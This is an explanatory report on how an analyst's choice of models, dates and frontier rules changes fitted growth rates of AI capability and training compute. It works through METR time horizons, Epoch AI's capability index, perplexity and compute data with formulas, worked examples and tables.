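# How the choice of frontier models changes fitted growth rates of AI capability

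## How is a growth rate fitted to AI capability scores?

Researchers often describe AI progress as a growth rate, such as capability doubling every so many months or rising by so many points a year. To calculate it, they score a series of models on a common measure, plot each score against the model's date, and fit a straight line to the points. Most researchers plot only frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The slope of the line is the growth rate, and it depends on both how fast the technology moved and which models the analyst included.

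A dataset from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how much the choice of models can matter. METR measures how long a software task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 197 days if the fit starts with models from 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. All three fits include the same recent models. The length grows about 3.6-fold per year at the slowest rate and about 17-fold at the fastest (own calculation from the doubling times).

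Forecasters extend such lines into the future. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, extrapolated its trend and projected that AI would manage tasks that take a human a month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR later estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, could manage tasks that take a human about 320 minutes. Going from 320 minutes to 167 hours requires about five doublings, which would take 2.7 years at the slowest of METR's three rates and 1.2 years at the fastest (own calculation).

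The growth rate also matters to policymakers. Many developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to measured capabilities, as Kwa and colleagues point out, so the growth rate affects how much time they have to prepare the next set. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a particular measure of progress as a basis for safety standards that all developers would share. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic with the company's own data and described the plan, in which labs would adopt common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. How soon a lab would reach such a limit depends on the slope of its trend.

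### Four measures of progress

METR's measure is the time horizon. METR first establishes how long each task in its collection takes, mostly by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI model attempt every task several times. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic (S-shaped) curve, one per model:

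p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how sharply p falls around that length.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates regularly, gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results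 on the rest. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026 the list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A line fitted to METR's numbers therefore depends on which models METR chose to test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with a different difficulty. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are informative only for a short while. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test can rank models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way to stitch many tests together. They assume that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty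 D and a slope α, and that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Epoch AI rates models and benchmarks on one scale, and compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can also share a scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests, because those models' scores show how the tests differ in difficulty.

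The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. These values are not unique, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and every difficulty increases by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. Ho and colleagues therefore chose a zero point and a unit, using an old benchmark called WinoGrande for both. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

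The paper acknowledges that describing each model with a single number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on a test with images, while some Google models do the reverse.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input to capability rather than a measure of it. Analysts fit trends to it in the same way, however, and the same selection problems arise. Developers often don't disclose the figure, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the training run, the chip's peak speed in the number format used, and the share of that peak speed the run achieved. Epoch AI puts this share at around 30–50% for large runs. An analyst who assumes 50% when the true share was 30% overstates the model's compute by two thirds.

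Pachocki proposed perplexity as the measure, and analysts usually plot its logarithm. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. (A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant.) To calculate log-perplexity, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, analysts take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then average the results. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the log-perplexity is 1.39. The perplexity is e to that power, or 4, which means the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

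OpenAI published perplexity scores for 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises two problems with this measure. It leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and it depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, which makes labs hard to compare. Neither problem rules out fitting a trend to one lab's models, as long as the test text and the way it is split into tokens stay fixed.

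### Which measures have a doubling time

Doubling is meaningful only for a quantity where zero means none of it. This is true of time horizons, measured in minutes, and training compute, measured in operations, so one value can be twice another. The ECI has no such zero point. Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, the same gap would be 67%, and any doubling time calculated for the index would also change.

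The ECI's trend is therefore a number of points per year. That number means little alone, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the size of a point is also arbitrary. But slopes on the same scale can be meaningfully compared. If the ECI rises 14 points a year in one period and 6 in another, the ratio between those slopes stays the same however Epoch AI stretches the scale.

Some analysts use the time horizon to convert gains on the index into a doubling time. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found a close relation (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), in which the time horizon grows as e^(3.69·C), where C is the capability score. Their frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, so the exponent rises by 2.03 a year. The time horizon therefore grows 7.6 times a year and doubles about every four months. The paper gives "around 5 months"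 in its main text and four in its footnote. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Both conversions describe doublings of the time horizon, and they hold only while the relation between the two measures does.

Log-perplexity is already a logarithm, so analysts give its trend in units per year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, perplexity itself would halve every 4.4 years (own calculation). This halving time may understate progress, because text is never fully predictable. Perplexity therefore has a floor somewhere above its theoretical minimum, and nobody knows how much of the distance to that floor a given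 fall has covered.

| Measure | Form of the trend | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling time | 207 days, models from 2019 to 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) |
| Training compute | Doubling time | 5.2 months, frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
| ECI | Points per year | 14, reasoning models since September 2024 (Epoch AI) |
| Log-perplexity | Units per year | Fall of about 0.156, OpenAI models since February 2026 (Cotra and colleagues) |

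### From scores to a slope

The analyst starts with a list of models and gives each one a date. Kwa and colleagues used the day the lab first publicly announced the model. The original GPT-3 was no longer available to test, so they ran the closest substitute that OpenAI offered and plotted the result at GPT-3's date rather than the substitute's own.

The next step is to decide whether to take logarithms. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage curves upward, but its logarithm rises in a straight line. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which amounts to fitting an exponential. It also tried a straight line without logarithms and a hyperbola, which climbs faster than any exponential, and reports that the exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than either. Training compute also needs logarithms, while the ECI and log-perplexity are fitted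 as they are.

The usual way to draw the line is ordinary least squares. Among all possible lines it picks the one with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If tᵢ is the date of model i, yᵢ is its score (or the logarithm of its score), and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, the slope is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Where y is a natural logarithm, the quantity grows as e^(bt), and it has doubled once bt reaches ln 2, or 0.693. Hence

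doubling time = ln 2 / b

Four models are enough to show how the calculation works. The time horizons below come from METR and the release dates come from Epoch AI. The calculation was done for this report.

| Model | Release date | Days since first model | Time horizon (minutes) | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 4.09 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 51 | 121 | 4.80 |
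| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 164 | 214 | 5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 273 | 320 | 5.77 |

The average date is day 122 and the average logarithm is 5.01. The top of the fraction is 256.4 and the bottom is 44,490, so the slope is 0.00576 per day. The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.00576, or about 120 days.

The formula weights each score by its model's distance from the average date, which is 151 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42 for GPT-5. A 10% error in the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 therefore shifts the slope about 3.6 times as much as the same error for GPT-5. An error that raises every horizon by the same percentage does not change the slope, because it lifts the whole line without tilting it. Kwa and colleagues say they trust their slope more than any single model's horizon for this reason, because an unusually easy task collection raises all the models' horizons together. Similarly,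 a wrong guess about chip utilization does not change the slope of a compute trend if it is equally wrong for every model.

Errors in capability scores distort the fitted growth rate most when they grow or shrink over time. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its logistic curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less (METR, 2026). METR also reported that its results were becoming "more sensitive to analysis choices" as models approached the limits of its tasks. The figures in the example predate the correction. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 alone dropped by 20%, the doubling time would lengthen from 120 to 138 days.

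### Epoch's table of scores

METR has measured a few dozen models, too few for many comparisons between ways of selecting them. The calculations in later sections therefore all use Epoch AI's public ECI table, which is larger. The version dated 1 September 2026 covers about 230 models released since the start of 2023. The table lists each model's name, lab, release date, score and a 90% interval for the score, but a few rows have no lab. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic on 9 June 2026, has the highest score at 162.48, with an interval from 159.33 to 165.76.

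The date of the score table matters because Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly. New results for one model can slightly change the scores of others, so a table from another month would give slightly different slopes.

The table also marks the models behind Epoch AI's own trend lines. Epoch AI splits the models into reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and non-reasoning models. Within each group, it keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier one. That leaves 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5, and 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The fitted slopes, rounded, are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The ends of the published lines give 14.2 and 6.4 (own calculation). GPT-4.5 is on the non-reasoning line with a score of 137.63,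 although o1, a reasoning model, had reached 142.67 two months earlier.

### What the analyst decides

Every fit of this kind depends on four decisions, and the table has an example of each. The first is the frontier rule, the stated criterion for including a model in the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 161.06 points, just below Claude Fable 5, so it qualifies under a rule that admits the best three models at any time but not under one that admits only record-holders. The second is where the sample starts and ends. Epoch AI began its non-reasoning line with GPT-4 because it judged, reasonably, that GPT-4 was the first genuine frontier model in the data. The third is which date to use for each model. The table gives the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo a release date of 25 January 2024. The fourth is which labs to include. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models on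 Epoch AI's line, so the frontier trend over that period is largely the trend of one company.

Statisticians use the term "analyst degrees of freedom" for choices like these, which an analyst can defend either way and which may change the result. A specification is one complete set of these choices, and it yields one estimate. Two options for each of the four decisions give 16 specifications, but analysts usually publish estimates from only one or a handful of them.

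Some of the differences between specifications arise because the fits measure different things, not because of error. The quantity an estimate is meant to capture is its estimand, and "the growth rate of AI capability" could mean the pace of the best model in the world, of a typical new release, or of one company's products. If progress had kept a single pace since 2019, METR's three doubling times would all have the same estimand and would differ only by chance. If progress sped up, 197 days is an average over the whole period and 89 days is the recent pace, and both can be right. Whether progress did speed up is disputed, and one of the four metrics Epoch AI examined showed no acceleration.

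The quantity being estimated can also change unintentionally. When METR replaced part of its task collection in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR judged the new tasks better and accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to use them. A forecaster who concluded from the two figures that AI progress accelerated over the winter would be mistaking the effect of the new tasks for faster progress.

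## Which rules decide that a model counts as frontier?

A frontier rule needs a measure for ranking models and a cut-off. The choice of measure matters because a rule that ranks by training compute may exclude a model that ranks first by capability. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon METR had measured, but Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with only about a tenth as much compute as Grok 3, which xAI released a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

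### Rules that rank the models

The strictest rule admits only models that are state of the art on release, meaning that they beat every earlier score. Epoch AI uses this rule within each group of models on the ECI. The resulting line describes the best model available at each moment, but the rule leaves few points to fit and excludes even a close second. A running maximum is also biased upward, because a score that is high by chance can set a record that later low scores don't reduce.

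One extreme model can also keep many later models from counting as frontier. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found seven models that set records for training compute between 2016 and 2022. When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind with exceptional compute budgets, the number of record-setters rose to nine because later models no longer had to beat those two. The doubling time for training compute shortened from 8.5 to 7.5 months. They advise against fitting trends to record compute budgets in general, because outliers are likely to dominate them.

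A top-N rule admits a model that ranked among the N best or largest at its release and keeps it in the sample after newer models overtake it. If N is 1, this is the record rule. A larger N gives more data points and makes the fit less dependent on any single model, but it also includes models further behind the leader. If the ranking begins with an empty list, the first N models all get in, however weak, so the analyst should rank them against models from before the sample starts.

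### Rules that set a threshold

A fixed compute threshold admits every model above a set number of operations. Governments use such thresholds to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set one at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 23 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2024 and forecasts that 165 will have done so by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ operations, its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models.

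A fixed compute threshold admits more models that trail the frontier as time passes, which makes the fitted growth rate too low as an estimate of the frontier's pace. When GPT-4 passed 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, only a frontier model could do so. By September 2025, the same threshold admitted Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used about 3% as much compute as Grok 4, the largest model in Epoch AI's table. The sample therefore contains only leading models at the start but includes many trailing ones by the end, and these lower the end of the trend line.

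A relative threshold moves with the frontier. For example, it might admit every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected this rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Regulators may value that stability, but they may prefer a fixed threshold if a model's danger depends on its absolute scale rather than its scale relative to the largest run.

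A relative threshold is sensitive to outliers because a single large model raises it for every later model. Before Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch AI's table was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model needed 5 × 10²⁴ to qualify. Grok 3 raised the requirement to 3.5 × 10²⁵. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.3 × 10²⁵, would have qualified easily if Anthropic had released it eight days earlier. A narrower band makes this problem worse. Epoch AI describes a 2023 analysis by Lohn that admitted only models within 10% of the previous record-holder's compute, and considers that definition more sensitive to outliers than a top-N rule.

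An analyst can also compare models with a trend instead of with the leader. Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others published within two years of it. They classed a model as "large-scale" if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above that group's average. The researchers first marked the unusually large models by eye, then looked for a threshold that would reproduce their choice. They acknowledge that other readings of the data are possible and that more than a dozen of the models could reasonably be placed on either side of the line.

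### Rules that go by developer or name

Another approach is to take the best model from each lab in each quarter or year. This spreads the points evenly over time and stops a lab with frequent releases from dominating the sample. It also gives a lab that trails far behind the same weight as the leader, and it drops the weaker model when a lab releases two major ones in the same period. The slope describes how fast a typical leading lab's models improve, which may differ from how fast the best models in the world improve.

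Analysts sometimes follow only numbered flagship releases, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are easy to identify and familiar to readers. But the developer decides which models get a new number, and the samples are tiny. In 2024, Epoch AI used five of OpenAI's flagship models and found that training compute grew 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0 to 62.6. When it used all the models that had ranked in OpenAI's own top ten, it found growth of 5.3-fold a year.

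The flagship figure averages two very different periods. On Epoch AI's estimates, compute grew about 134-fold a year from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (own calculation). Epoch AI therefore judged that a trend with slowing growth would fit the flagships better, and that the larger sample better represented OpenAI.

The remaining rule is to use whatever models an evaluator has chosen to test. Every fit to METR's time horizons starts with this rule, even if the analyst then applies a stricter one.

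### How much the rule changes the answer

The table below applies several rules to one dataset to show how much their fitted growth rates can differ. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for notable models, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ending in September 2025. This report's calculation ranks each model against every earlier model in the dataset and fits a line to the logarithm of compute.

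| Rule | Models admitted | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | 5 | 4.6-fold |
| Top 5 at release | 21 | 5.6-fold |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 35 | 3.5-fold |
| At least 10²⁵ operations | 23 | 2.3-fold |

The individual rates are rough because the window is short and three models from 2025 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4) strongly influence every row. The order of the two threshold rules is easier to explain. Unlike the fixed threshold, the relative one moves, but only when a model sets a new record. It stayed the same for the 14 months in which Gemini 1.0 Ultra held the record, and mid-sized models such as Llama 3.3 70B joined the sample during that time.

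Epoch AI found a similar gap over a much longer period when it changed its definition. Its 2022 work used the 0.76-standard-deviation rule, but in 2024 it switched to the running top ten because this was simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what its researchers intuitively meant by a frontier model. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 5.3-fold a year under the new rule (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7), doubling every 5.0 months, and 3.7-fold a year under the old rule (3.4 to 4.0), doubling every 6.4 months. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 4,200 and the second by about 700 (own calculations).

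The choice of N made almost no difference by comparison. Epoch AI repeated the fit for every N from 5 to 20, and the growth rate stayed between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year. One likely reason is that the tenth-largest model trails the largest by a roughly constant factor, so adding lower ranks lowers the fitted line without changing its slope.

This stability could make the growth rate seem more certain than it is. Sevilla and colleagues' rule also looked stable when they lowered its threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations, which changed the doubling time for large-scale models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. On a logarithmic scale, the steepest slope among Epoch AI's values of N is about 3% above the shallowest, whereas the slope under the new definition is 27% above the slope under the old one (own calculation). A test that varies only N therefore misses most of the uncertainty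 about the rule. Epoch AI's published range of N also starts at 5, so it does not cover the record rule.

Outliers can still distort the growth rate fitted to a top-ten sample. Epoch AI estimated that frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero excluded, and 3.3-fold with them included. Including the two systems made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

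A later study by Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into three causes: faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. It compared top-5, top-10 and top-15 samples and found no statistically significant difference in the overall slope or in the share of each cause. The share from more chips changed the most, from 48% of the growth in the top-5 sample to 40% in the top-10 sample. Growth in the very largest runs may depend more on adding chips, but this difference could be due to chance.

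### Why distance from the trend gives a flatter line

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares selection rules most directly. It starts with 276 notable models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Its main sample is the 41 that ranked in the top ten for training compute at release, and the cost of training these grew 2.4-fold a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). It also tests three other selection rules. Two gave similar growth rates, while the third, which selected the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend, gave slower growth.

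To apply that rule, the analyst fits a line to all the models and keeps those farthest above it. According to the paper, this imposes "an artificially flat floor" on the sample and leaves out many earlier models. The floor is parallel to the line fitted to all the models, so the sample's slope partly depends on the slope of that line.

Suppose, for example, that the five largest runs in an early year used between 3 and 15 times as much compute as the trend predicts, and that the five largest runs in a late year used between 10 and 50 times as much. A top-5 rule keeps all ten models, so its fitted line captures the widening gap between the largest runs and the trend. A rule that keeps only models with at least ten times the compute the trend predicts includes all five late models but perhaps only the largest one or two early ones, so its fitted line starts too high and rises too slowly. The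 same effect may explain why Epoch AI's old definition, which also measured distance from an average, gave slower growth than its new one.

Cottier and colleagues also preferred the top-ten rule because rules that use percentages or distances from a trend depend on how many ordinary models the database contains. If researchers added a hundred small models, a "top 10%" rule would admit ten more models although nothing at the frontier had changed. A top-ten rule would admit the same models, as long as none of the new ones was among the ten largest of its time. Cottier and colleagues found the growth rate "moderately robust" to N, the number of top models included, with similar results for 3, 5, 10 and 20. They chose 10 to have enough data.

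### The dispute over "AI and Compute"

An older disagreement about training compute shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a frontier rule from other causes. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

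The sample held only 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The first two criteria have no numerical cut-off, so another analyst could not have reproduced the list. OpenAI put important results with modest compute in an appendix and did not use them for the trend. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AlphaGo Zero took nearly 20,000 times as much compute as the transformer, based on OpenAI's figures (own calculation).

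Later analysts found slower growth. In 2021 Lyzhov added seven models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, released three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues then collected 123 systems and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022.

Over the same years, the wider sample gives nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI's narrow one, so the narrow sample does not seem to have exaggerated the trend. For September 2012 to December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues had 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months is well within the margin of error, which runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues' results for other periods explain the slower figure.

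| Period | Doubling time, all models | Doubling time, large-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large models may have appeared around 2015, in which case OpenAI mixed two trends. They favor the second explanation, partly because funding for the largest models had jumped, but do not claim to be sure.

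For all models, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half. A single line can be flatter than the lines for both halves only if the level drops between them. Here, the line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. This drop occurs because the database contains more small models from the later years, since typical AI systems are unlikely to have shrunk twentyfold in a month. Part of the slowdown between 3.7 and 5.7 months therefore comes from a change in which models the database covers.

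OpenAI's figures imply about 1.4 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, more than 200 times less. Epoch AI had earlier noted that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to produce training data, so the revision may reflect a narrower definition of training. With the new figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero would then no longer be a record, because Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute in 2016. From AlexNet to GNMT, the doubling time is 3.5 months (own calculations). The rapid growth that OpenAI reported is therefore still visible up to 2016, even though AlphaGo Zero, the model in OpenAI's headline, is no longer evidence for it.

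As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates growth of five-fold a year since 2020, using a top-5 rule applied only to language models. The 90% interval is four-fold to six-fold, or a doubling time of about 4.6 to 6 months. This growth is much slower than OpenAI's 2018 figure and about twice as fast as the 2022 figure for large-scale models, but the figures are not directly comparable because the period, the rule and the type of model all differ.

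### Selection by coverage

Every frontier rule can only select from a list of models that somebody compiled. For time horizons, METR decides what is on the list. It tries to evaluate notable releases but has limited capacity, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. It also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

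Practical obstacles also affect which models get a score. An evaluation takes about a thousand runs and typically at least one to two weeks, because METR has to set up the model, check for cheating and often restart failed runs. For open-weight models, METR also needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of the data, since many of the tasks are private. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 had no time horizon.

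One untested model can change a short trend. The worked example with four of METR's time horizons gave a doubling time of 120 days. If METR had not tested o3, it would have been 111 days, and if METR had tested o3 but not GPT-5, 124 days (own calculation). Random gaps would average out in a long series, but an evaluator that focuses on risk probably misses weak models more often than strong ones.

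Some critics go further and charge that METR adds a model only when it expects the model to advance the frontier, which would make a steady upward trend almost automatic. METR's record of updates does not fit this charge well, because it includes several open-weight models, which have generally trailed the best closed ones. METR added DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models in June 2025, gpt-oss-120b in August, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November.

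Even if METR's list did contain only models that improved on earlier ones, that would guarantee an upward trend but would not determine how steep it is. The slope depends on how large each advance was and when it came. If labs had taken twice as long to produce the same models, METR would have found a doubling time twice as long. The critics have a stronger case if they mean that METR's list can't be used to measure how fast typical models improve, because METR did not choose it to represent typical models.

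Compute databases also have gaps. Epoch AI's fit for notable models since 2010 uses 428 of the more than 2,700 models in its database. The others are too old, do not meet its criteria for notability (such as a thousand citations or a state-of-the-art result), or lack a date or a compute estimate. Kumar and Manning point out that coverage is better near the frontier, because a very large model usually meets at least one of the criteria. Coverage is worse for recent months because the database lags behind releases, so they excluded 2024 from their fit.

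Missing information can affect the fitted growth rate more than the formal rule does. When Cottier and colleagues left out models that ran on Google's own chips, whose cost is uncertain, their sample fell from 41 models to 22 and the growth in training cost rose from 2.4-fold to about 3-fold a year. None of the values of N they tried changed the result as much. Information is also missing for the newest models, since many developers no longer disclose how they trained them. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, from July 2025, but labs may have trained larger models since then without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

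## Why do frontier models and all models give different growth rates?

A trend fitted to record-holding models estimates how fast the best available model improves, while a trend fitted to every listed model estimates how fast the typical release improves. Because these are different quantities, the two growth rates can differ and both be correct, but it is a mistake to use one to answer a question about the other.

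Some questions concern only the best model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that evaluate AI, measures each study's distance from the frontier, so it compares the models in the study with the highest-scoring model on the ECI that was available at the time, not with a typical one. A safety commitment that takes effect at a certain capability level also depends on the best model, because the first model to reach that level triggers it.

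Other questions require data on the whole range of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), for example, builds a price index for AI services, which has to cover models of every quality. In this index, the price of a given level of quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Earlier studies that followed only the cheapest model to reach a fixed benchmark score found much faster falls, in one case tenfold a year. Those studies covered different periods and scores, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from measuring a different quantity.

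### The median and the best in Epoch's table

Epoch AI's table has 23 models from the first half of 2023, with a median ECI score of 98.2, and the best is GPT-4 at 126.2. It has 41 models from the first half of 2026, with a median of 149.4, and the best is Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. Over those three years, the median rose by 51.2 points, or 17.0 a year, while the best score rose by 36.3 points, or 12.1 a year. The table below adds the years in between (own calculations from Epoch AI's scores).

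| First half of | Models listed | Median score | Best score | Gap | Models named as 13 billion parameters or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 98.2 | 126.2 | 28.0 | 13 |
| 2024 | 31 | 119.8 | 130.0 | 10.2 | 11 |
| 2025 | 33 | 139.6 | 147.5 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 2026 | 41 | 149.4 | 162.5 | 13.1 | 0 |

The gap between the median score and the best score narrowed mainly in the first year, when the median rose by 21.6 points and the best score by only 3.8. In the last year the gap widened, as the best score rose by 15.0 points and the median by 9.7. An analyst whose data started in 2024 would therefore conclude that the best score rises faster than the median, at 16.2 points a year compared with 14.8.

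Models with few parameters, shown in the last column, account for 3.5 of the 5 points a year that separate the two growth rates over the full three years. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with few of them are usually weaker. Many developers put the parameter count in the model's name, as in LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion. Small models with such names make up more than half of the list in early 2023 and are absent in early 2025 and early 2026. Without them, the 2023 median would be 108.8 instead of 98.2, and the median would have grown by 13.5 points a year instead of 17.0.

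Developers were still making small models. Another Epoch AI dataset, of open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card, includes three models of about 8 billion parameters from the first half of 2025, but none of them is in the ECI table. Epoch AI says that its benchmark collection prioritizes models near the frontier and tends to underrepresent small open ones. Minor models may also lack the four benchmark results that Epoch AI requires for the index. The 2026 median therefore describes only the models that Epoch AI scored, which are probably stronger than the typical release.

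Some of the catching up may be real. Epoch AI's analysis of gaming hardware included ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In data through August 2025, the best small open models gained about 125 rating points a year, while frontier models gained about 80. This suggests that small models were closing the gap, although the best small models may have improved faster than typical ones.

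Comparing 17.0 with 12.1 also assumes that a point on the index means the same at 98 as at 150. Epoch AI designed the scale to be linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Zhu found that the distances between models on a similar scale, also estimated from benchmark scores, can change with the choice of benchmarks. Removing six benchmarks that models might have seen in training barely changed the models' order, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to falling prices. Growth rates depend on the distances between models, so they can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable.

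### When small models make the trend flatter

Adding small models can also slow the fitted growth. If F(t) is the score of frontier models at time t, w(t) is the share of trailing models in the sample, and g(t) is how far they trail on average, then

average score = F(t) − w(t) · g(t)

The average rises faster than the frontier when w · g shrinks because trailing models become rarer or catch up. It rises more slowly when w · g grows, as it does under a fixed compute threshold. If w · g stays constant, the average and the frontier rise at the same rate.

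Suppose Epoch AI had scored small models as thoroughly in early 2026 as in early 2023. For small models to make up the same share of the list, it would have needed to add about 53 of them to the 41 models it has. If none of those 53, which would be more than half the list, scored above 130, the median would be at most 130 and would have grown by at most 10.6 points a year. The median would then have risen more slowly than the best score, even though developers had released the same models (own calculation).

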